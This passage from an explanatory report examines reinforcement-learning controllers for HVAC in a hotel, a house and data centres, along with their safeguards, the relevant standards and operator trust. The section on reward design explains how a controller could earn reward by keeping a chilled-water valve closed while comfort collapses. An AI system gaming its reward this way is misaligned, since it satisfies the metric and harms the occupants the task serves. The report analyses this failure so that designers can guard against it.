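A lost command causes more trouble when it goes undetected. Suppose the controller lowers the setpoint from 20°C to 18°C, but the message never arrives and the house stays at 20°C. If the log shows the command as carried out, the controller may learn that the house holds its heat far better than it does. An MPC system with a fixed model would lose only that one action. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat and leaving the step out of the training data if it doesn't match.

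The hotel software had the opposite mismatch. At one point, the status of 78 of the 104 room units showed the learned controller as active, although the software was sending them no commands. Ali and colleagues' tests caught this before it could cause problems. In ordinary use, an operator who trusted that status would have attributed the old controller's actions to the learned one.

### The first days

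The Indiana controller began by imitating the old thermostat. Mulayim and colleagues count this imitation among their safeguards, and it should keep a new controller's early actions close to familiar ones. But after this training, the controller's weight on temperature was about zero, so keeping the house warm counted for almost nothing in its decisions. The thermostat had held a steady temperature, so copying it may have given the controller too little information about how strongly to correct a cold house.

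On the first day the program updated itself every two hours instead of every night, and the weight rose to about one, but not soon enough to prevent a complaint on the second day. Of the failures described here, this one most clearly affected people. Mulayim and colleagues suggest setting the weights beforehand by scoring trajectories sampled from past weather and temperature data against the reward. An engineer could also have spotted a weight near zero before switching the controller on.

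A restart can cause a similar problem. If a program can't load its trained network and silently replaces it with one that has random weights, it will send meaningless commands while every status light stays green. The hotel software does not start if the trained network fails to load.

### A reward for closing the valve

In the hotel, a closed chilled-water valve saves energy and lets the room get hot, so the reward has to make comfort worth the energy. Leaving out small penalties for moving and opening the valve, it is

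r = 0.4 × comfort + 0.6 × energy

The comfort term is 0 when the temperature is within 0.5°C of the target and falls to −1 at 2°C away. The energy term is negative when the unit uses more than a reference amount of energy. Ali and colleagues set the bonus for using less than the reference to zero because the controller could otherwise earn reward by keeping the valve closed while comfort collapsed.

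In an invented example, the reference is 0.2 units of energy, with a penalty of 1.5 for each unit above it and, in one version, a bonus of 1.5 for each unit below it.

| Situation | Energy used | Comfort term | Reward with bonus | Reward without bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve open, room comfortable | 0.5 | 0 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Valve closed, room at least 2°C too warm | 0 | −1 | −0.22 | −0.40 |
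| Valve open on a very hot day, room comfortable | 0.7 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.45 |

On an ordinary day, closing the valve scores better than keeping the room comfortable only if the reward includes the bonus. On the very hot day, closing the valve scores better even without the bonus, −0.40 against −0.45, because the comfort penalty is capped at −1 and the energy penalty is not. Whether this can happen in the hotel depends on how the real energy figures are scaled. For the small fan-coil units, Ali and colleagues dropped the energy term from the reward, which largely removes the incentive to close the valve.

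The cap on the comfort penalty also caused a problem. In one simulated training run, the temperature was more than 2°C from its target in 11–51% of the steps. The penalty is the same at 3°C as at 6°C, so starting to correct a large error did not reduce it. These reward problems arose in design and simulation. The controller is still in shadow mode, so it has not overheated any guest rooms.

### What a command passes on its way to the equipment

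Fixed bounds on actions are the simplest safeguard. At one Trane site, the controller had to keep the condenser-water flow between 700 and 5,400 gallons a minute, whatever its networks predicted. In Indiana, a rule outside the learning program blocked any setpoint below 17°C. Bounds like these hold even if the learned model is completely wrong, as long as the software applies them. However, they only restrict commands, so a permitted setpoint can still be bad for that day's weather. Narrowing the range to exclude every bad choice would also remove most of the saving.

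Limits on sensor readings are weaker, because Luo and colleagues' program keeps readings within them only if its predictions are correct. Even a sound model leaves some risk. If prediction errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation equal to the program's safety margin, an action predicted to only just meet that margin would breach the limit about one time in six.

A learned prediction can also be badly wrong. During one of the hotel project's simulated training runs, the value function predicted a return of −34,000, whereas actual returns in a later experiment were around −30. According to Gamble and Gao, Google's 2018 data-centre controller eliminates actions in which it has low confidence, but that helps only if the confidence estimate is sound. The hotel software has a similar weakness because it can promote a unit from shadow mode to active control after as little as five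 hours if the predicted rate of comfort violations is below 40%. An operator can also promote a unit directly.

After these checks, the software limits the size of each change. In the hotel, a valve may move at most 10 percentage points in one five-minute step. The software measures the change from the last command the equipment carried out, whether the learned controller or the BMS issued it, so a handover cannot cause a sudden jump.

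The invented hotel room from the discussion of simulators shows what this achieves. Every five minutes, its temperature changes by the heat gain minus 0.005°C for each percentage point of valve opening. With a heat gain of 0.3°C, a valve at 60% holds the room at its target of 23°C. In the first two cases, the policy asks for a closed valve whenever the sensor reads below 23°C, and the sensor either gives one false low reading or sticks at 22.6°C. In the third, the sensor works but a faulty policy closes the valve by 3 percentage points at every five-minute step.

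| Fault | Rate limit | Warming after 5 minutes | After 30 minutes | After 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One false reading | None | 0.30°C | 0.30°C | 0.30°C |
| One false reading | 10 points | 0.05°C | 0.05°C | 0.05°C |
| Stuck sensor | None | 0.30°C | 1.80°C | 3.60°C |
| Stuck sensor | 10 points | 0.05°C | 1.05°C | 2.85°C |
| Slow drift of 3 points a step | None or 10 points | 0.02°C | 0.32°C | 1.17°C |

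The rate limit removes most of the effect of a single false reading. When the sensor is stuck, the limit delays the warming by only about 12 minutes. It has no effect on slow drift, because no single change is large enough to trigger it. The hotel software also makes valves hold their position for three steps and ignores changes of less than 2 points, which would slow some of these faults but not stop them. The rate limit has seldom been triggered in its first weeks of shadow operation.

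Limits on learning can have the same gap. If the reference point for the hotel controller's nightly penalty moved with each new policy, a shift of one point a night would add up to 28 points in four weeks. Ali and colleagues would catch this because one of their four-week criteria requires the typical valve command to stay within 5 points of the original policy's.

### Checks inside the plant

The BMS or DCS can reject a command that has passed all of the developer's checks. At the Trane sites, the BMS ran its own safety checks and could alter an action before passing it to the equipment. The on-site check in Google's data centres is useful mainly because different software runs it, so a bug in the cloud program doesn't disable both checks. Neither check will catch a wrong limit if both use it.

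An altered command creates the same danger as a lost one. If the BMS raises a setpoint from 5°C to 6°C and the learner's log still shows 5°C, the learner will attribute the result to the wrong action. The hotel project therefore records the command that the equipment carried out.

### Handing back control

The arrangement with Trane made it easier to stop the learned controller than to start it. The plant could return to the old rules automatically or by hand, but once someone had switched the controller off manually, it stayed off until Trane switched it back on. This prevents a controller with an unresolved fault from taking over again as soon as the readings look normal. It also gives somebody a reason to find out what went wrong, though the plant loses some savings while the controller is off.

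A badly timed handover can upset a plant. If the learned controller has been making unusually cold condenser water, an immediate return to a warmer fixed setpoint may slow the fans abruptly while the chillers are still adjusting. Google's design switches to a neutral state when the controller breaks a limit, and smooths the transfer.

The hotel software returns a unit to shadow mode when its measured rate of comfort violations reaches 60%, so a room could be uncomfortable more than half the time before the software intervenes. A strict threshold, however, might remove a controller for violations that would have occurred without it. In the one simulated comparison for which Ali and colleagues give figures, the violation rate was already 57.4% without the learned controller. It would probably be better to compare each unit with its own record under the BMS.

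Because the demotion rule uses measurements, it works even when the learned model is wrong, but not when the measurements are wrong. In the stuck-sensor example, the reading stays at 22.6°C, within half a degree of the target, so the software records no violations as the room gets hotter. The conventional rules would have the same problem if they used that sensor.

An independent safety trip with its own sensor and logic avoids this problem because it works regardless of which controller chose the setpoint or what the other sensors read. But its protection is narrow, because no trip exists for a setpoint that only wastes energy for six months.

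### The evidence on serious incidents

The published accounts of the trials discussed so far describe no injury, wrecked machine or overheated data hall caused by a learned controller. This is mildly reassuring, but the trials provide little operating experience, and such incidents could have happened elsewhere.

Even the longest record, about four years at Yokkaichi, is too short to show that serious incidents are rare. If they occurred at random, a plant that averaged three every four years would still have a 5% chance of going four years without one. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per century would take about 300 plant-years without an incident. Adding up years from different plants would also assume that their risks are alike, even though a hotel valve and a gas-processing plant have little in common.

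Failures may also go unreported, because most accounts come from developers or their customers, who have little reason to publicise an accident. Even an honest report may not mention the learned controller. If a stuck sensor leads a policy to choose a setpoint that trips a chiller, the maintenance log may record only a sensor failure.

Near misses would be more informative than disasters because they are more common. Luo and colleagues describe why the plant was switched away from their controller, but not how often this happened for each reason. Owners could judge reliability much better from a monthly count of automatic returns to conventional control, with causes, than from the absence of a disaster. The count would be easy to publish, since the BMS can log every change of controller.

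### Standards, guidance and law

Existing guidance generally supports putting conventional protection around a learned controller. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers three cases: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. (Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly.) A learned controller that supervises a chiller with conventional safety trips fits the second case. A policy that decided when to trip the chiller would fit the first, and an engineer would need much stronger evidence that it worked.

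The report gives advice rather than requirements, as the certification company Nemko explains. ISO/IEC is preparing a more detailed specification, TS 22440. It plans for the second part to give guidance on topics including the use of conventional safety functions to protect a system that contains AI. The third part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, will give examples of application. It was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

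On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and government agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published cybersecurity guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, including a BMS or DCS. The first of the four principles is to understand the particular risks of AI in these systems, according to CDO Magazine's *CISA Unveils 4 Principles for the Secure Integration of AI* (2025).

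CISA names drifting process models and bypassed safety processes among the risks. Recalibrating sensors, as happened in the Trane trials, can cause the drift, and well-meant tuning could lead to a bypass. Luo and colleagues relaxed some of their controller's limits together with Trane. If a controller's developers could relax such limits alone, they would be judging the safety of changes that improve their own results.

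The European Union's AI Act, a law adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of high-risk systems will have duties that include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, but these duties did not yet apply as of October 2026.

The Act's recitals give water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm control in cloud computing centres as examples of safety components. A program that chooses energy-saving setpoints above independent trips does a different job and is probably not a safety component. The cooling of an ordinary office building is also not on the list of infrastructure. The owner of a district heating network would find the classification harder to avoid if a learned program replaced the trip.

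## How operators weigh savings against opacity and the risk of failure

Where the law allows a learned controller, operators still decide whether to switch it on. Most of the evidence about their attitudes comes from Uptime Institute's yearly surveys of data centres, whose questions concern AI in general, not RL. Managers of ordinary buildings may well be more relaxed, because a bad setpoint in an office mostly produces complaints, while a data hall can overheat within minutes.

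### What Uptime asked

Each year from 2022 to 2024, Uptime asked data-centre owners and operators whether they would trust artificial intelligence (AI) "to make operational decisions in a data center", assuming it had been "adequately trained with historic data". The share answering yes fell from 76% in 2022 to 64% in 2023 and 58% in 2024, according to *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2024* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024). Between 502 and 557 people answered each year.

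With random samples of that size, the 12-point fall would be very unlikely to occur by chance, and the 6-point fall would be borderline. But the respondents are volunteers, and different people may answer each year. The 2022 figure is also unclear, because a recap of an Uptime Institute roundtable gives it as 57%, not 76%, and describes confidence as growing. The later report may have left out undecided respondents. If they made up a quarter of the sample, 57% of all respondents would be 76% of those who had decided.

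In 2025 Uptime replaced the question with a list of uses. It asked respondents to select all the uses, if any, for which they would "allow AI to make operational decisions in a data center", again assuming adequate training. The results are in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2025* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025), and Donnellan and colleagues repeated the question in 2026.

| Use of AI | 2025 (630 answers) | 2026 (613 answers) |
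|---|---|---|
| Analysing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Writing operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
| Controlling equipment, such as setpoints | 35% | 31% |
| Arranging shifts | 21% | 24% |
| Changing configurations | 14% | 16% |
| None of these | 6% | 9% |

These figures don't form one series with the earlier ones. Comparing the 58% of 2024 with the 35% for equipment control would suggest a sharp fall in trust, while comparing it with the roughly 94% who accepted at least one use would suggest a sharp rise. Respondents in 2024 may have had different uses in mind, with some who answered yes thinking of alarms and some who answered no thinking of setpoints.

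Even within the new question, most changes between 2025 and 2026 are small enough to be chance, including the drop from 35% to 31%. The change was clearer in a separate question about the benefits of AI in operations, where the share who expected a lower risk of human error fell from 51% in 2025 (633 answers) to 40% in 2026 (618 answers). In 2026, just over half of respondents expected better efficiency, but only about a third expected fewer equipment failures or outages. Many operators therefore seem to regard AI as a way to save energy or labour that does nothing for safety.

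### What the answers can't tell

The "operators" in these surveys include more than the people who watch the plant. Donnellan and colleagues list senior executives, IT managers, design engineers and consultants among the respondents, as well as facilities managers and their staff. The published results on AI do not separate these groups, so an average would hide any disagreement between them. An executive responsible for the energy bill could easily disagree with a technician who responds to alarms at night.

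The 31% could understate support for a controller that works within fixed bounds, as every controller in the plant trials did. Donnellan and colleagues describe the equipment-control option as setting parameters "within pre-defined ranges", but the option printed with the results leaves out the ranges and refers only to control of equipment, with setpoints as an example. Some respondents may therefore have pictured a program with no limits.

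In 2025 Donnellan and colleagues wrote that most respondents believe AI capable of controlling equipment poses an unacceptable risk and will not use it. That claim goes beyond what the survey asked, because respondents might leave the option unticked for reasons other than risk. Their plant might already run well, or no product on the market might have impressed them.

The configuration question is even more hypothetical. According to Smolaks, it assumes fully automatic configuration of electrical and mechanical equipment, which no known product offers. The low score is probably weak evidence about learned controllers for cooling, several of which are on sale.

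### Why trust might be low

Donnellan and colleagues raised several objections to AI control in 2024 besides opaque decisions and unclear accountability. Extra network connections give attackers more ways in, and the control system can itself become another point of failure. A better algorithm would not remove these risks; even a perfect policy that runs in the cloud, for example, needs the network link.

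They also observed that trust had fallen as operators learned more about AI, but suspected that this was partly because of news coverage of failures in generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Simple, proven models in industry get much less attention. In FOSS Force's *Will Generative AI Be the Robot Running the Data Center?* (2024), Uptime's chief technology officer, Chris Brown, similarly said that generative systems get most things right but occasionally get something "spectacularly wrong", and that one or two mistakes could be a big problem in a data centre, where everything has to be right.

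Brown added that many people are uncomfortable with independent control itself, whatever program is used. If he is right, better-informed operators would still hesitate. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) provides some evidence against this view, reporting that operators are shifting their spending on resilience towards automation and controls. Perhaps operators object only to automation whose rules they can't read.

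Operators also have some reason to discount sales claims. In 2024, 91% of vendors thought AI would probably be widely used in data centres within five years. Donnellan and colleagues note that the industry had heard similar promises about technologies such as digital twins and augmented reality, which had produced only modest results.

### What one outage is worth

Suppose a data centre's cooling draws 1 MW on average and electricity costs $0.08 per kWh. Cooling then costs about $700,000 a year, and a controller that cuts this by 10% saves about $70,000. If the site had the 2026 survey's average PUE of 1.52, its computers would draw at least 1.9 MW, and the saving would be at most about 3.4% of its total electricity bill.

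Now suppose the controller makes an outage more likely. The saving disappears, on average, when

extra yearly chance of an outage = (yearly saving − yearly running cost) ÷ cost of the outage

If the controller costs nothing to run and an outage costs $1 million, the operator breaks even when the controller raises the annual chance of an outage by 7 percentage points, or about one extra outage every 14 years. A fee of $30,000 a year would lower that threshold to 4 points.

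| Average cooling power | Energy saved | Value per year | Cost of an outage | Break-even extra chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 10% | $70,000 | $100,000 | 70 points |
| 1 MW | 10% | $70,000 | $1 million | 7 points |
| 1 MW | 10% | $70,000 | $10 million | 0.7 points |
| 1 MW | 5% | $35,000 | $1 million | 3.5 points |
| 100 kW | 10% | $7,000 | $1 million | 0.7 points |

The outage cost is the most important input and the least certain. In the 2026 survey, 77 people who had experienced a significant, serious or severe outage estimated the cost of their worst one. Of these, 29% put it under $100,000, 52% between $100,000 and $1 million, and 19% higher. If every outage cost the minimum for its band, the average would be $242,000 and the break-even would be 29 points. The true average is higher, perhaps much higher, because the top band has no upper limit. If outages cost $50,000 in the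 bottom band, $500,000 in the middle and $5 million in the top, the average would be about $1.2 million.

An increase of seven percentage points in yearly risk is large. Donnellan and colleagues found that 47% of 715 respondents' organisations had experienced an impactful outage in the past three years, and 27% of those rated their worst outage significant or more serious. Combined with the 19% above, this means that about 2.4% of organisations had an outage costing over $1 million in three years, or about 0.8% a year. The estimate is rough because the 19% represents only about 15 people and each organisation reported only its worst outage. But to cancel a $70,000 saving at $1 million per outage, a controller would have to raise the yearly chance of such an outage nearly tenfold, from about 0.8% to 7.8%.

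By this calculation, refusing a well-protected controller looks too cautious at a typical large site, but not at sites where an outage is very expensive or the saving is small. In one server room in the trial by Zhan and colleagues, the controller saved about 4 kW, worth about $2,800 a year at the same electricity price. A rise of 0.28 percentage points in the yearly chance of a $1 million outage would cancel that saving.

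Operators also need to know how much a controller adds to the risk of an outage, and nobody knows this. Showing with 95% confidence that a controller causes fewer than seven outages per hundred plant-years takes about 43 plant-years without one. For the server room's 0.28 percentage points, it would take more than 1,000 plant-years. Vigilent claims its product has caused no outages since 2008. That record might meet the 43-plant-year standard if enough sites use the product, but Smolaks does not say how many do.

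### When a controller might lower the risk

A controller that makes fewer mistakes than people could also lower the risk of failure, so the operator would have fewer outages as well as savings. In the outage analysis, 92% of 220 respondents said that human error had contributed at least slightly to their serious outages.

How much a setpoint controller can help prevent outages depends on what causes them. One of the largest outages of 2025 began with a procedural error during cooling maintenance. A chiller failed, and the 11-hour outage disrupted trading at CME, which runs financial exchanges from a data centre owned by CyrusOne. Choosing better water temperatures would not have prevented that error. Most outages don't start with cooling, and in 2026, 56% of 85 respondents gave power as the primary cause of their latest one.

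A controller can also change how long people have to react. When cooling stops, a data hall stays within its limits for a period that engineers call thermal ride-through. In 2024 Donnellan and colleagues warned that this period is getting shorter, partly because racks are denser and partly because some operators have raised the temperature of their halls. Running halls warmer is a common way to save cooling energy.

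Suppose a data hall warms by 1°C a minute without cooling and its servers can tolerate 35°C. If the hall starts at 24°C, staff have 11 minutes to restart the chillers. If a controller has saved energy by letting the hall run at 27°C, they have eight. Even if the controller never causes a cooling failure, it could turn one that staff would have fixed in time into an outage. An operator who objects to a setpoint within the permitted range may be worried about this lost time, which neither the energy meter nor the temperature limit reflects.

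### Who gains and who gets the blame

The calculation above treats a data centre as a single party, but the owner gets the saving and the operator takes much of the blame for an outage. An operator who expects a 1% extra chance of an outage that would damage their career, and no share of the saving, would be sensible to refuse, even though the owner could expect a net gain of $60,000 if an outage costs $1 million.

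The owner doesn't bear the whole cost of an outage either. Uptime asked about direct, opportunity and reputation costs, but in the most expensive outages the losses fall largely on the businesses that own or operate the affected applications. A company that rents out space may pay a contractual penalty far smaller than its customers' losses. Owners can therefore be too willing to take the risk while their operators are too cautious.

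Some owners gain more than others. Smolaks reports that cloud companies and colocation companies (firms that rent out data-centre space) run some of the most advanced pilots. They have two incentives that a hospital with one server room lacks, since outsiders scrutinise their published efficiency figures and they can repeat a successful project across many sites.

A manager could reduce the mismatch by deciding in advance who is responsible for what. For example, the owner might accept responsibility for any setpoint within the approved limits, and the operator for responding to alarms. The operator would then not have to defend choices made by a neural network. None of the trial accounts discussed so far describes such an agreement in detail.

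### Building trust on a record

Most AI in data-centre management in 2023 gave advice, according to Uptime Institute's *Operators' trust in AI drops* (2023). ENEOS Materials had its controller give advice for six months before letting it move valves. An advisory stage is an obvious place to start because it gives operators evidence from their own plant, including times when they followed advice they doubted and it worked.

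Operators have little time to check frequent decisions carefully. A controller that acts every five minutes produces 288 recommendations a day. At half a minute each, reviewing them takes 2.4 hours, and after a week of sensible advice most people will probably approve without looking. It would be better to show operators only the recommendations that differ from the old rules by more than an agreed amount. Operators can also learn more about the new controller from these recommendations, because one that matches the old setpoint doesn't test it.

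An advisory stage can also miss rare conditions. Six months in one plant may pass without a heatwave, so an operator can have good reason to trust the controller in ordinary conditions and still not know how it behaves in others. Extending its authority by condition as well as by time would address this. For instance, the controller could act alone up to an outdoor temperature it has already handled, and only advise above that.

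An off switch makes trying a controller less risky, but only if operators feel free to use it. By ENEOS Materials' own account, its operators phoned a manager to ask whether they could stop the controller, even though they already had the means to do so. This suggests that some were unsure of their authority or their judgement. An owner who wants the switch to count as a safeguard should probably tell operators that they don't need permission to use it and won't have to justify a false alarm.

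Operators get firmer evidence when they regularly compare the new controller with the old rules. At the site with the $70,000 saving, returning to the conventional controller for one day a month would lose about $2,300 a year. The owner would get fresh data for the energy baseline, and the staff would see both controllers in similar weather and find out before an emergency whether the fallback still works.

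Operators can learn little from other companies. Donnellan and colleagues wrote in 2026 that few organisations have used AI built for data centres, and that those with experience are in no rush to publish because they might give away an advantage. No single owner can accumulate the plant-years needed to measure a small risk, so a shared, anonymous record of incidents would help. Data-centre operators already have a model in Uptime's confidential database, where members report failures, most of them near misses.

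### Whether explanations improve decisions

In the invented example of the Trane controller's four candidates, a useful display might show that the chosen action should draw 16 kW less than the most cautious one and bring the water in the shared pipe to 6.7°C, against a limit of 7.0°C. The program already computes these numbers, so showing them would take almost no extra work. A kernel policy like the one at ENEOS Materials could list the training situations most like the current one, and warn the operator when none are similar.

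Operators often ask for explanations, but an explanation can make them more confident without making them more accurate. The difference between confidence and accuracy shows up only when some of the advice is wrong. For example, an operator might see 100 recommendations, 90 good and 10 bad, where accepting a good one saves $10 and accepting a bad one costs $200.

| | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Correct decisions | Net result |
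|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72 | 4 | 78 | −$80 |
| Explanation that only reassures | 86 | 9 | 87 | −$940 |
| Explanation that exposes faults | 86 | 1 | 95 | +$660 |
| Operator rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 10 | $0 |

The reassuring explanation raises the number of correct decisions from 78 to 87, because most of the advice is good and the operator now accepts more of it. But the operator also accepts nearly all the bad advice, which leaves the plant much worse off. Researchers who measured only correct decisions or operator satisfaction would conclude that the explanation helped. Rejecting all advice produces few correct decisions but leaves the plant better off than in either of the first two cases, and some experienced operators may see the matter roughly this way.

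None of the plant trials discussed so far tested explanations in this way. By the company's account, the team at ENEOS Materials retrained any policy that was hard to explain. This practice can keep strange policies out of the plant, but it isn't evidence that operators caught more errors afterwards.

A plant that already has a training simulator could test fairly cheaply whether explanations help operators tell good recommendations from faulty ones. The experimenters would give all the operators a mixture of both, add explanations for half of them, and count how many recommendations of each kind they accepted. Some faults should come from bad sensors, because an explanation produced by the controller's own networks uses the same readings and the same model as the recommendation. If a temperature sensor sticks, the explanation will be wrong even though it is coherent and detailed. A reading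 from another sensor would help the operator more than a longer explanation.

If a short explanation can fully describe a policy, an engineer can probably replace the policy with a readable rule, as happened with the MPC system in Blum's office building. A short explanation of a more complex policy has to leave something out, and the operator won't know what is missing.

### Too much trust and too little practice

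Operators can trust a controller too little or too much, and mistrust gets most of the attention. *Building trust* (Weinschenk, 2024) notes that many employees approach AI tools with some mistrust, which can slow the tools' introduction. Excessive trust takes longer to develop, because a controller has to work well for some time before people stop watching it.

If a controller makes 288 recommendations a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, the operator sees a harmful one about every five weeks, after thousands that were fine. Nobody stays equally alert through all of them. During an advisory stage, a manager could measure how often operators catch errors by occasionally inserting a wrong recommendation, which the software would block if the operator approved it. If operators catch only two out of ten, the plant's risk assessment shouldn't count on their approval as a safeguard.

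Operators may also trust their instruments too much. When Uptime first asked about the quality of operational data in 2026, more than 90% of the 610 respondents, on average, were very or mostly confident in it. Many of them may be right, but Luo and colleagues found stuck and miscalibrated sensors at working plants, and Donnellan and colleagues warn that growing automation may test this confidence. A person who hears an odd noise from a chiller has information that a controller relying on a faulty sensor lacks.

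The fallback to manual control can get worse over the years as operators lose skill, even if the software doesn't change. Uptime Institute suggests that AI tools could help companies fill entry-level posts faster by simplifying some jobs. This appeals to employers because experienced staff are retiring and 53% of 607 respondents had difficulty finding qualified candidates in 2026, up from 46% a year earlier. But operators also learn less from simplified jobs. Experienced operators lose skill when they stop running a plant by hand, and people hired after the controller arrived may never have learned how.

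Operators get little practice at running a plant themselves when its controller is reliable. If the controller hands back control four times a year and five teams share the shifts, each team faces a handover about once every 15 months. Some of its members will have changed jobs by then, since a third of the survey's respondents reported losing staff to other employers. Handovers also tend to happen when a sensor has failed or the weather is unusual, so a new operator could first have to run the plant when it is hardest to run.

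The monthly day under the old controller would help here too. If the five teams took turns, each would get two or three planned handovers a year, in calm conditions and with a colleague present. At a column like the one at Yokkaichi, where an operator used to work the valves by hand, a practice day means returning to manual operation, with some risk to the product. Managers there might prefer staff to practise on the simulator, which can also reproduce rainstorms and sudden losses of waste heat that wouldn't occur on a quiet day at the real column.
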